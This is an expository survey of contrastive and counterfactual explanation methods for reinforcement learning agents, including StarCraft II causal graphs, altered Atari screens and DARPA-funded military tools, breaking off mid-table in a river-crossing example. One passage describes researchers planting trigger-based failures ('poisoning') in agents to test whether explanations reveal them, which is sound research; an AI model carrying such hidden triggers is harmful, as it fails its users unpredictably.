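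Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*. The agent did not run this simulation when it chose its action, so the simulated consequences need not be its reasons. The agent might avoid the right-hand route because of an unrelated cue and escape the monster by luck. The simulation helps someone judge the two plans, but it isn't evidence of why the agent preferred one of them.

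Van der Waa and colleagues asked 82 people to choose between pairs of example explanations for the grid. Participants tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole policy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's understanding of the agent.

### A causal graph of StarCraft II

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) used a diagram of how StarCraft II works. They reduced the game to four actions (build a supply depot, build a barracks, train soldiers, attack) and nine variables, such as the numbers of workers, depots, barracks and soldiers. They drew arrows between the variables by hand and labelled each with an action. When the agent trains soldiers, for example, the number of soldiers depends on the numbers of depots and barracks.

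The hand-drawn graph shows only which variables affect which. A program uses regression to fit an equation to each link, based on moments recorded during the agent's training. To explain why the agent built a depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the program keeps only its first and last links.

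For a why-not question, the program also works out the conditions under which the other action would have been best and reports where these differ from the actual situation. In an example from Madumal and colleagues, the agent has one depot and two barracks, and someone asks why it didn't build another barracks. The program calculates that a barracks would have been the right choice if the agent had three depots. It then outputs the explanation that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

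This answer explains little because barracks also lead to soldiers and destroyed buildings, so the stated goal favours neither action. The contrast between one depot and three is useful, but the sentence leaves out those numbers. The calculation also does not use the agent's Q-values. The graph has no variable for the size of the enemy's army, so it could never produce the answer that the agent was preparing for a large attack.

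The researchers checked the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action, assuming it would choose the one with the biggest effect on a variable. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a walking simulation. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often one would be right by always guessing the agent's most common action.

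They then ran a study with 120 people, recruited online and divided evenly into four groups. One group watched the agent play without explanations. Another saw which variables an action was likely to increase. The other two received answers from the causal graph, one in an abstract version and the other in a more detailed one. Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

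| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal graph, abstract | 10.90 |
| Causal graph, detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The abstract version did significantly better than both no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8, so the group without explanations had learned very little. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the means were 10.90 with the abstract graph and 8.47 without explanations, or about 5.5 and 4.2 correct predictions out of eight. Participants did slightly worse on the four clips that required them to combine chains of causes they had seen separately.

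Participants also rated the explanations on a five-point scale. The table gives the abstract graph's lead over the two comparison groups.

| Rating | Lead over no explanation | Lead over relevant variables |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.71 (p = 0.061) | 0.87 (p = 0.012) |
| Sufficient detail | 0.75 (p = 0.039) | 1.01 (p = 0.002) |
| Satisfying | 0.63 (p = 0.082) | 0.74 (p = 0.029) |
| Helped understanding | 0.33 (p = 0.497) | 0.40 (p = 0.316) |

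Four ratings of trust (whether the agent seemed safe, reliable, predictable and worthy of confidence) showed no significant differences.

This is some of the better evidence for any explanation of an agent, because participants had to make predictions that could be wrong. But it doesn't show that the contrasts helped, since participants could ask both "why" and "why not" and saw part of the graph each time. They may also have learned more about how StarCraft II works than about how this agent plays. Anyone who knows that soldiers require depots and barracks can predict a sensible player's next move fairly well.

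Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that someone must supply the graph beforehand, but argue that drawing the arrows by hand is much easier than writing the equations, and that one can test the arrows against data. Such a test would catch a wrong arrow between two variables in the graph, but probably not a missing variable.

### Predicting the future in readable terms

Lin, Lam and Fern wanted the consequences in an explanation to be the ones the agent uses to choose. Their agent first predicts a list of features that people can understand, such as how much damage each base will suffer, and then calculates its Q-values from those predictions alone:

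Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a))

Each *F* predicts how much of one feature will accumulate if the agent takes action *a* and follows its policy afterwards. *C* is a neural network that combines the predictions. Reward decomposition is the special case in which the features are types of reward and *C* adds them up.

To explain a preference for action *a* over *b*, the program subtracts one list of predictions from the other. It then uses the integrated gradients method to weight each difference by the average slope of *C* along a straight line between the two lists. The weighted differences add up exactly to the gap between the two Q-values. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that integrated gradients can still be a poor guide to how a model behaves, even though its results add up to the right total. If there are many differences, the program reduces them to a minimal sufficient explanation.

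Lin and colleagues tested the method on Tug of War, a two-player game they built in StarCraft II. The map has a top and a bottom lane, with a base for each player at opposite ends of each lane, and the first player to destroy an enemy base wins. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings for it. The buildings produce three types of unit (Marines, Immortals and Banelings), each strong against one of the others and weak against the third. An agent with 17 features learned to win nearly every game against its training opponent.

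In one game, enemy Immortals were advancing in the top lane, and the agent bought buildings there. The explanation compared this choice with a foil, the alternative of spending as much as possible on the bottom lane. The agent predicted that its top base would lose 80% of its health under the foil and almost none under its own choice, and this difference dominated the explanation.

In a second game, against an unfamiliar opponent, a large force attacked in the bottom lane. The agent had enough money to stop it but bought only one Baneling building there and lost the base. The explanation compared this with a larger purchase for the same lane. The agent had predicted that the larger purchase would hold the base, but it gave more weight to the damage it expected the saved money to do later in the top lane. Lin and colleagues found that the agent had probably never lost to such an attack in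 training, and they suggest training it against more varied opponents. Retraining it that way would test whether this gap in training caused the mistake.

They also checked the predictions against simulations of the agent's play after each possible action. The average errors were small by the end of training. But the check used situations that arose in the agent's own play, so it is weaker evidence about surprises such as the bottom-lane attack.

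As with reward decomposition, designers have to choose the features and train the agent around them. Lin and colleagues present case studies but no user study, so it is unclear whether people would find such mistakes without expert help.

### One why-not question, worked through

Suppose a player of Tug of War asks why the agent bought Marines for the top lane and not for the bottom one. An experimenter restores the game to the moment before the purchase, makes the agent's choice, and lets the agent play to the end. After repeating this 1,000 times, the experimenter does the same with the foil. The numbers here are invented:

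| Result | Top lane (agent's choice) | Bottom lane (foil) |
|---|---|---|
| Health lost by own top base, as the agent predicted | 5% | 80% |
| Health lost by own top base, in simulation | 10% | 75% |
| Health lost by enemy's bottom base, as the agent predicted | 20% | 25% |
| Health lost by enemy's bottom base, in simulation | 20% | 60% |
| Games won, in simulation | 70% | 45% |

Buying for the bottom lane, the foil, would have cut the top base's health by about three-quarters and the chance of winning from 70% to 45%. The agent expected roughly this damage, so here its reason is also correct in the simulator. But it badly underestimated how much the foil would hurt the enemy. An explanation based only on its predictions would be faithful to the agent but would give the false impression that the foil gained little.

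The simulation has its own bias. The agent takes over after the first purchase, and it may be poor at following up an attack it would never have started. The 45% is the foil's success rate when this agent continues the attack, and the player who suggested the foil might do better.

The choice of foil matters too. If the experimenter also tries splitting the Marines evenly between the lanes and wins 78% of the games, the agent's purchase was not the best one available, even though it would look well founded when compared only with the bottom lane.

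### Redrawing the screen to change the action

The methods so far keep the situation fixed and change the action. A counterfactual state is instead an altered situation, as close as possible to the real one, in which the agent would have acted differently. If Ms. Pacman takes a detour on the way to a pill but would have gone straight there without the ghost, we can reasonably conclude that the ghost caused the detour.

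Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained networks to draw Atari screens on which the agent would have acted differently. An encoder network compresses the screen into 16 numbers, and a second network learns to predict the agent's action from them. The encoder learns to prevent this prediction, so its numbers describe the scene but carry little information about the action. A generator learns to redraw the screen from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to rely on the probabilities for any part of the picture that varies with the action.

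To produce a counterfactual, the program starts from *z*₀, a compressed version of the agent's internal activity on the real screen. It looks for a nearby *z* that makes the desired action *a*′ more probable, by minimising

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(z, a′))

The first term keeps *z* close to the original, and the second falls as the probability of *a*′ rises. The generator receives the new action probabilities along with the original 16 numbers and draws the altered screen. The user sees the real screen, the altered one and a map of the differences.

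The formula's weak point is that it checks the action on the internal activity and not on the finished picture, so the generator might draw a screen on which the agent would take a different action.

Olson and colleagues first asked 30 people to rate how real the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. Real Space Invaders frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00, and pictures from a simplified version of the method 1.93. They report no significant difference between real frames and counterfactuals, but that doesn't show the two looked equally real, and a gap of almost one point is considerable.

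In a second study, 60 people tried to tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that couldn't see its own ship. The agents had similar scores. Participants watched a video of each, chose the one they thought was faulty and said what it couldn't see. They then examined ten explanations for each agent, saw a tally of the objects they had marked as important, and answered again. Half the participants saw counterfactual states as explanations, while the rest saw the closest real frame, out of 25 million stored ones, in which the agent acted differently.

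| Explanation | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Closest real frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

Nobody in either group had named the fault from the videos. The real frames confused people because even the closest match could be very different, with many more aliens or a new game in progress.

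The counts are more dependable than the paper's statistics. The paper gives two different p-values, 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹, for the improvement with counterfactual states. In one place it also reports a significant improvement with real frames, although its table shows a decline. The researchers used a stronger setting for the faulty agent's generator to make the changes easier to see. This may have helped people tell the agents apart, but it is less likely to explain why 18 participants identified the ship.

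### Whether the agent really switches

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) showed the altered screens to the agents and recorded how often they took the intended action. With Olson and colleagues' method, the agents did so for only 17% to 28% of the screens. They had five or six actions available, so choosing at random would have matched the intended action 17% to 20% of the time.

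Most of the pictures were therefore false as counterfactuals, yet they helped 27 of 30 people find the faulty agent. Huber and colleagues suggest that this is because the method tends to leave unchanged any object that has nothing to do with the agent's action, and the ship never moved in the faulty agent's pictures. People only had to notice which object stayed still, even if the pictures were wrong about what would make the agent act differently.

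Huber and colleagues' method sorts stored screens into groups by the action the agent took. A generator learns to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, much as other networks turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. A second network checks whether the result looks like a screen from the game and which action it matches. The generator must also be able to restore the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs no access to the agent's internals.

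The agents took the intended action on 46% to 59% of the altered Ms. Pacman screens and 53% to 70% of the altered Space Invaders screens. These rates are much better, but more than half the screens still failed for two of the three Ms. Pacman agents. A tool could discard the failures, because checking a screen takes only one run of the agent's network.

These agents normally receive four successive frames, but the method alters only the latest, so for the check the researchers fed the agent four copies of the altered frame. Everything on the screen then appears to stand still, which might by itself change the action. Giving the agent four copies of the unaltered frame would show how often that happens.

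In a user study, people saw five important moments from the play of each of three Ms. Pacman agents and tried to name the object that mattered most to that agent. They scored an average of 1.65 out of 3 with the new counterfactuals, 1.18 with those of Olson and colleagues, and 0.80 with no counterfactuals. The new method's advantage was significant in both comparisons (p = 0.038 and p = 0.001). It did not help people choose which agent would score more points or survive longer, or make them more satisfied.

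The exclusions may have favoured the new method. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and dropped anyone who never looked at a counterfactual. This rule couldn't remove anyone from the group that wasn't given counterfactuals, so that group kept all 30 members. The group with the new method kept 23, who may have been more diligent on average than the 30.

The same check could apply to Madumal and colleagues' answer about the barracks, which implies that the agent would have built one if it had had three depots. An experimenter could set the game to three depots and see whether the agent builds a barracks. Atrey and colleagues used this kind of game-state intervention to test claims from saliency maps.

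### Whether the situation could occur

One of Olson and colleagues' pictures of the game Seaquest shows two player submarines, although the game has only one. Such a picture, like a blurred screen, may reveal little about how the agent plays.

Ratings of realism catch errors like this but miss subtler ones. In Pong, a picture with the ball at the bottom and the opponent's paddle at the top looks normal, but the opponent follows the ball, so its paddle would rarely be there. A stricter test is to search recorded play for a similar situation, or to look for a sequence of moves that leads to it. The closest real frames pass this test automatically, but in Olson and colleagues' study they were too different from the original to be useful.

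A situation that the game cannot produce can still be informative. The lazy opponent in the altered Pong never appeared in training, and it exposed a shortcut the agent had learned. An experimenter may need to break correlations that always hold in play to find out what an agent depends on. But asking what the agent would have done in a slightly different game requires a situation that the game can produce.

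### Many counterfactuals for one decision

Any one of several changes can often reverse the same decision. Ms. Pacman might have gone straight to the pill if the ghost had been absent, farther away, or blue and therefore edible. Each change suggests something different about the agent, and a tool that shows only one can mislead even if what it shows is correct.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how one measures size. Deleting a ghost changes fewer pixels than moving it to another corridor, which alters both the old place and the new one. But moving a ghost is the more ordinary change in the game, where ghosts move all the time. Olson and colleagues measure the change in a compressed version of the agent's internal activity, which is closer to what drives the decision but hard for a user to interpret.

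They considered letting people explore the alternatives themselves, but decided against it because many target actions produced no visible change and users would need guidance. They acknowledge that this reduced the variety people saw. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to let people ask questions in ordinary words. Someone can propose a different action at a given moment or a different style of behavior, such as more aggressive or more conservative, and the system compares the future states and rewards. This makes it much easier to try several foils, but it adds a step that can fail because the language model has to interpret "aggressive" in the context of that game.

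### Whether contrasts help people

The case for contrastive explanations rests largely on how people explain things to one another, and experiments with agents give it mixed support. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared complete descriptions of a policy with descriptions of how it differs from a policy the reader already knows. Complete descriptions were generally more effective when they were the same length as the contrastive ones or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. A contrastive description can be shorter, but the reader has to remember the other policy to use it.

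*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports better results for agents that people program with beliefs, goals and plans rather than train with rewards. Contrastive explanations were much shorter than full ones, and their median length did not grow with the length of the full explanation. Participants reported more trust, better understanding and more confidence that the system was correct, but these are their own opinions. The paper also warns that providing explanations carries some risk.

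In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), participants supervised a system that steers ships away from collisions. They liked being able to compare its proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, and one said the comparison had made the proposal easier to accept in one trial. That is good only if the proposal was right, and a study would need to include some bad proposals to find out whether the comparison makes those easier to accept too.

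Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining agents. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, from August 2026, adds that researchers have applied them only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

Teams of agents raise a further problem, because the reason for one agent's move may lie in what the others are doing. In *MEASE*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) summarise a team's play as a list of joint actions and the times to perform them. To test the summary, they ran it in place of the trained policy, and it won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the policy. This shows that the summary contains enough information to win, but not that the networks chose their moves for the same reasons. The method does not produce contrastive explanations, but one could write a foil plan in the same form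 and run it against the same opponents. Because the whole team would follow the foil from start to finish, the result would not depend on how well the trained agents could continue a plan they had not chosen.

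## Explanation tools built for military simulation agents

Military agencies funded several of the best-known studies of how to explain agents. Greydanus and colleagues acknowledged funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, and Atrey and colleagues worked under a US Air Force contract. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), also funded tools for people who use AI systems but did not build them. Some of those tools explain agents that fight in simulated battles.

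### What DARPA wanted explained

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for bidders, divided the test problems in DARPA's programme into data analysis and autonomy. For autonomy, teams would train systems to make decisions on simulated missions, according to the call for proposals quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*. Gunning (2017), under the same title as the briefing, listed what a user might want to ask such a system: why it did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

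Saliency maps, reward bars and contrastive explanations mostly address why an agent acted as it did. To learn when the agent fails, a person needs to know how it performs in many situations, so a good record of past results might help more than an explanation of any single decision.

Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the programme's aim was for people to trust these systems appropriately. If an agent is about to fail, a good explanation should make people trust it less. So a study that finds only that trust went up hasn't shown that the explanation worked.

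### An agent with a script

Charles River Analytics, a company in the programme, began with Amidar, the maze game that Atrey and colleagues also used. The company and its university partners trained a DQN agent until it regularly finished all or most of the first level (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, 2021). The agent seemed to play cleverly, heading towards an enemy and turning into a side passage at the last moment. The team wanted a program that could produce explanations of such moves, for example that the agent went west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have kept going.

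The program never produced sensible explanations, because the agent did not react consistently to the altered situations. After long debugging, the team began to suspect the agent instead of the program. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, and moved the player elsewhere. Every time, the agent's score fell sharply, even when the altered level was no harder.

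Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations, which made its actions "fundamentally unexplainable". They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so, but doesn't know what the character would do in an unscripted scene.

That goes a little too far. A memorised move still depends on something, and the company's earlier paper on the same game suggests that the agent used the enemies as a signal for how to act. "It turned because the enemies were in that arrangement" could be a faithful explanation, and an experimenter could check it by rearranging them. But people hope for a different kind of reason, and this one gives little idea of what the agent will do in a new situation.

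The team tried other training methods and environments, and every method overfitted to some degree. More varied training helped. In the platform game CoinRun, after training on 10,000 variants, a PPO agent coped with 90% of new variants and a DQN agent with 80%. In CartPole, where the agent must keep a pole upright, the starting positions varied far more in the test than in training. PPO balanced the pole for 500 steps in 92% of tests and DQN in 82%. MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the environment, was the best at lasting 50 steps, which was as far ahead as it was practical for the team to let it plan. Over 500 steps, it did better than DQN but worse than PPO.

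It is worth testing an agent from a military simulation in slightly altered scenarios before explaining its behaviour, because it may have only memorised responses. If so, an explanation in terms of threats and objectives will be false, however good the explanation method is.

### Showing people that an agent is brittle

In their earlier paper, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021), the company's researchers had tried to show users how well an Amidar agent copes with its situation. Their display plots two measures during the game. One is the error in the agent's estimates of future reward, added up from the present moment *N* to the end of the game:

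E = Σₜ |Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Gₜ|, for t ≥ N

where Gₜ is the discounted reward the agent goes on to collect. The program has to finish the game before it can calculate this, so it cannot show the error live.

The other is the distance from the current situation to the nearest one in the agent's training data:

D = min ‖F(s\*) − F(s)‖²

Here s\* runs over the stored training situations, and F is the activity in the network's next-to-last layer. A large distance indicates that the current situation is unfamiliar to the agent. A small distance is weaker evidence that the situation is familiar, because it depends on how the network represents the screen. If a change on the screen doesn't affect that representation, the distance will not reflect it, even if the change matters a great deal in the game.

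The display also shows how well the agent would do if someone added a passage, filled in part of the board or moved the player. A green border means the agent would earn more than 75% of its usual reward, and a red border means it wouldn't. These boxes are the most trustworthy part of the display, because they only show how the agent performs when the game changes and don't explain its reasons.

Eighteen people tried the system, some with the explanations and some with only the video of the game. They then rated statements on a five-point scale.

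| Rating | With explanations | Without | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.32 | 2.60 | 0.058 |
| Acceptance | 4.02 | 2.67 | 0.03 |

The abstract reports a significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but the difference in trust was not significant in the paper's analysis. The p-value for trust also matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. The acceptance questions asked whether the interface helped people understand how the agent would perform, so an interface with explanations would be expected to score higher than one that showed only the game.

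Participants also looked at 36 still images and predicted how well each of three agents would do. Those with explanations were only slightly more accurate, although they had about 15 minutes of training and the others had less than five. People liked the display but showed little sign of learning when to trust the agents.

### CAMEL

For its main study, the company moved to StarCraft II and built a tool called CAMEL, short for Causal Model to Explain Learning. In the game, two groups of five marines defend a base against waves of three enemies called roaches, which appear around the edges of the map. The player gets 20 points for each surviving marine and up to 100 for the health of a supply depot. A person can command both groups, which is difficult because it divides their attention, or hand one group to a trained agent. The agent helps in some situations and does harm in others, so players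 have a reason to learn when it helps.

CAMEL describes each moment of play with variables a player would recognise, such as the marines' health or the number of enemies in the top half of the map. It fits a causal model to these variables and the agent's actions over several hundred games. To explain an action, it searches for changes to the variables that would make the model predict a different action. In an example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the agent would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half. Players read these explanations after the game, next to a replay.

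The developers claim that the model was over 99% accurate on games outside its training data. This is encouraging, but predicting ordinary play is easier than predicting counterfactuals. Suppose that whenever there are many roaches in the top half, the marines there are also short of health. A model could predict the agent's moves equally well from either variable, but the agent might respond to only one of them. The obvious check is to put three enemies in the top half, change nothing else and see whether the agent goes to A3. Neither XAITK nor Druce and colleagues report having done this.

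The user study gives some indirect evidence. The experimenters "poisoned" the agents so that in certain situations they would stop attacking and walk towards the enemy. One rule applied when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The agents did badly in about a third of the waves.

The participants had each spent 50 to 100 hours playing StarCraft II. They played alone, then with an agent, and then with an agent after studying CAMEL's explanations. Druce and colleagues, who published the full results separately, report that the explanations helped players understand the agents and perform better in the game. They found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Players became better at deciding when to use the agent, and many drew enemies out of the bottom left quarter so that the agent wouldn't fail.

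That trick works only if the rule is real, so the explanations must have conveyed something true about the planted failures. This is better evidence than a questionnaire about trust. But, as with Greydanus and colleagues' hint pixels, the experimenters had planted something easy to find. Their rules combined positions, health and numbers of units, the kinds of things CAMEL's variables describe. If an agent failed because of an accidental pattern on the screen, CAMEL might have no variable for it, and its explanation would have to cite another cause.

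An experimenter coached each participant through the display, and participants had to read explanations aloud several times and reflect on them before exploring on their own. Since the explanations came in the last stage, some of the improvement may also have come from practice.

Even with a perfect causal model, CAMEL would have too many counterfactuals to show. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with a standard example from philosophy, in which flowers die because the gardener didn't water them. The flowers would also have lived if the Queen of England had watered them, but nobody would call her failure to do so an explanation. People rule her out without thinking, but a program needs a way to rank the possibilities, and the team found no general one.

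### When people reject a correct explanation

Some participants in the CAMEL study understood an explanation but refused to believe it. They complained that it "made no sense" because no human player would fail in that way. The experimenters, who had planted the failures, said the explanations were correct. These participants judged the explanations by how plausible they sounded, and a faithful explanation of a strange agent is likely to sound implausible.

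Other participants attributed a personality to the agent, and one said it was "scared of the big enemies". When the agent did something simple, such as attacking the nearest enemy, people described elaborate tactics and intentions. After a few bad failures, several participants decided that the agent was terrible and became reluctant to use it even where it would have helped.

Clear examples of good and bad play, together with consistent explanations, corrected some of these beliefs. Druce and colleagues also suggest that a simpler, more predictable and less capable agent might make a better teammate than a stronger one whose behaviour is hard to follow, but they did not test this.

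### Borrowing the Army's debriefing

Other researchers also found that showing an explanation achieved little by itself. In a DARPA project on systems that answer questions about pictures, Moffitt, Montes De Oca and colleagues report limited benefits from showing saliency maps, sentences or lists of features beside the answers. In *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021), the explanations marked risks on a map of the drone's flight plan. Explanations given after a decision had only a small effect on how well people could judge which drone was better for a mission. Stefik and colleagues came to think that explanations would help more before the decision, while the person and the program are still working on it together.

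*From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes what the Oregon State University group did after testing reward bars and saliency maps in a tank game. The group suspected that people couldn't form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of the game, so they built an agent that had one. They then noticed that people also had to invent their own method for working through the new agent's explanations, and that this was using up much of their effort.

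In the mid-1970s the US Army devised the after-action review, in which a leader goes back over a training exercise with soldiers and asks what was supposed to happen, what did happen, why, and how to do better. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts this into a procedure for one person assessing an agent.

A facilitator first explains the rules and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, the assessor predicts what should happen, then watches what happens. The assessor then writes down why it happened, with the agent's explanation available, and proposes changes. At the end, the assessor draws conclusions about the agent as a whole. Asking for a prediction before showing the move discourages people from just going along with the agent.

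### A search tree as the explanation

The agent played Tug of War, the StarCraft II game with two lanes that Lin and colleagues also used. It chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead, with three neural networks:

1. A ranking network scores every available purchase, and the agent keeps the best 20. It does the same for the opponent and keeps the best 10.
2. A transition network predicts the state of the game after each combination of purchases. The agent then repeats the process from there, with fewer options.
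3. An evaluation network estimates the chance of each way the game could end from the final predicted states. The agent assumes that each side will make its best move and works back to the purchase with the best result.

The explanation is part of this search tree, which the agent used to make its choice. It shows possible purchases, the opponent's expected replies, the predicted states and the resulting chances of winning. In the later version, the display shows only five of the 20 purchases the agent searched. It also doesn't show how the networks arrived at their predictions, and one participant asked, "Where does the % come from?"

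In the first of two exploratory studies, 11 students used a paper version of the tree to review every third decision of a game. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised. But several became sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base. The tree could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead.

In the second study, 11 people saw the search tree and another 11 saw only the values of the agent's immediate options. Both groups reviewed the same decisions.

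| Statements that drew on the explanation | Search tree | Values only |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 23 | 7 |
| Inferences | 16 | 9 |
| Reports of a flaw or confusion | 9 | 4 |

The two groups found different kinds of flaws, which is more interesting than the difference in counts. People who saw only values criticized the agent's strategy, for instance because it had left money unspent. Some of those who also saw the tree noticed false predictions, such as the agent expecting an attack in the bottom lane when it came in the top one. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small for meaningful statistical comparisons and provides little evidence about whether people understood the agent accurately.

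### Finding known errors

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure itself in a larger experiment. The researchers gave the same search tree to 65 people who had played real-time strategy games but never taken a course on AI, and chose by coin toss who would follow AAR/AI. Everyone looked for problems in two of the agent's decisions, where the researchers knew of ten errors. One error was the agent's prediction that the enemy would have two Immortals in the next round, although the enemy had only one building to produce them and each building makes one per round.

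| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 | < 0.0001 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 23.3% | 8.0% | < 0.0001 |
| Share of reports that were known errors | 17.9% | 11.6% | 0.046 |

Khanna and colleagues write that people with AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any given error, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference when read as a likelihood. The average share of errors found was about three times as high with AAR/AI as without it. For each of the ten errors, more people found it with AAR/AI than without.

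Even so, people with both the procedure and the explanation missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and about four in five of their reports did not match a known error. Some of those reports were probably fair objections to the agent's strategy, because the researchers had told participants to report anything they considered a problem.

Part of the benefit of AAR/AI may have come from making people look more carefully. Participants who used it had to answer more questions and finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the others could move around freely. Encouraging that care is arguably the purpose of a procedure, but the experiment doesn't show whether an Army-style review works better than any other checklist.

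The researchers found these errors by using scripts to search for objectively wrong predictions, then checking the results by hand. They exaggerated some of the errors to make them easier to notice. An organisation assessing its own agent could run similar scripts, so it would need people more for errors that a script can't recognise, such as the agent underrating a particular kind of attack. It is unclear how well AAR/AI helps people find those errors.

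The experiment also did not test whether the errors affected the agent's choices. If a false prediction lies on a branch the agent would have rejected anyway, correcting it will not change the move. An experimenter could test this by correcting each prediction and running the search again. The study did not measure whether people would then rely on the agent at the right times, which AAR/AI is meant to help them do. A follow-up, *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, extends the review from single decisions to whole games, but illustrates it with a worked scenario rather than an experiment.

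### Displays for planners

Some military explanation tools have been described, but there is little evidence about how well they explain an agent. *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training* (Rinuado, Leonard and Morey, 2024) describes how the US Army's Engineer Research and Development Center has trained agents to play the enemy in a naval wargame for comparing courses of action. The center's researchers have also built prototype displays for mission planners and the people who train the agents. These include charts of training results, heat maps of the agents' routes, pictures of the networks' weights, and graphs of ablation tests.

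A heat map can show a planner that the enemy ships usually go north, but not why. The weights would mean little even to a specialist. Ablation, which usually means removing parts of a system and measuring the effect, comes closest to testing what the agent depends on. The researchers built the prototypes to get feedback from prospective users. Their feedback can show which displays people want, but not whether people interpret them correctly.

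Kitware, a software company, developed *MIXTAPE* with Penn State University on an Army contract. MIXTAPE trains teams of agents in StarCraft II and other environments, and Kitware wants commanders to use it to assess courses of action that agents recommend. The company can turn elevation data into StarCraft maps, so that agents train on real terrain. Kitware mentions user studies of performance, usability and trust, but reports no results from them and no test of whether the explanations are faithful.

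MIXTAPE combines several kinds of explanation, and each would need a different test. Its reward charts plot each type of reward over a game, so a viewer can see, for example, when agents put reaching an objective ahead of fighting. If the charts show the rewards agents received, they accurately record what happened, but they don't show what reward an agent expected when it chose an action.

Another display shows the policy as a diagram of states and the transitions between them. Kitware says the diagram was particularly valuable for understanding failures. To test whether it captures enough of the policy to win, one could use it to choose actions in place of the policy, as Wai and colleagues did with their summaries of team play.

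MIXTAPE also looks for coordination by grouping agents whose networks show similar patterns of activity. But two agents facing the same enemy might show similar activity without coordinating. Moving one of them while keeping the other's view of the battle the same would help show whether they are coordinating.

Kitware is experimenting with using a language model to describe what agents do in recordings of games, and hopes that such models could write after-action reviews automatically. A model that is given only the recording has no access to the agents' networks, so anything it wrote about why they acted would be a guess based on their visible behavior, as was the players' belief that their agent was afraid of big enemies.

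## Whether explaining the agent can justify its plan

Even if one of these tools worked perfectly and a commander knew exactly why an agent had recommended a course of action, the commander would still have to decide whether to carry it out. Experiments on the neural network can test an explanation of why the agent chose the plan, but nothing inside the network can settle whether the plan is sound, because that depends on the ground, the troops and the enemy.

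Defence sources don't always distinguish between explaining an agent and justifying its plan. In JED's *Speed Alone Won't Bridge the AI Trust Gap* (2025), Druce argues that to trust an AI system's course of action, people need a mechanism to "unpack" the reasoning behind it. DARPA's DISCORD programme, which invited proposals in May 2026, aims to build an engine that generates tactics from live sensor data and simulation. According to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA releases DISCORD solicitation*, the engine should produce "explainable outcomes" that commanders can validate, which would foster trust. The wording doesn't make clear whether commanders would validate the explanation or the tactics.

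A test framework for reinforcement learning hosted by SERC, a US systems-engineering research centre, treats robustness testing, explanation, and validation against known solutions as separate tasks (SERC, 2021). A novel plan has no known solution to compare it with, so it is tempting to accept an explanation of the plan as validation.

### A river crossing

In an invented land battle, three battalions have to capture a town on the far side of a river, which they can cross by a bridge in the north or a ford in the south. The enemy keeps a reserve of tanks near the ford. An agent trained in a simulator recommends a feint, in which one battalion pretends to attack at the ford to keep the tanks there while the other two cross the bridge. The staff had planned to attack at the ford with all three battalions.

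| Plan | Chance of capturing the town, in simulation |
|---|---|
| Bridge, if the reserve falls for the feint | 90% |
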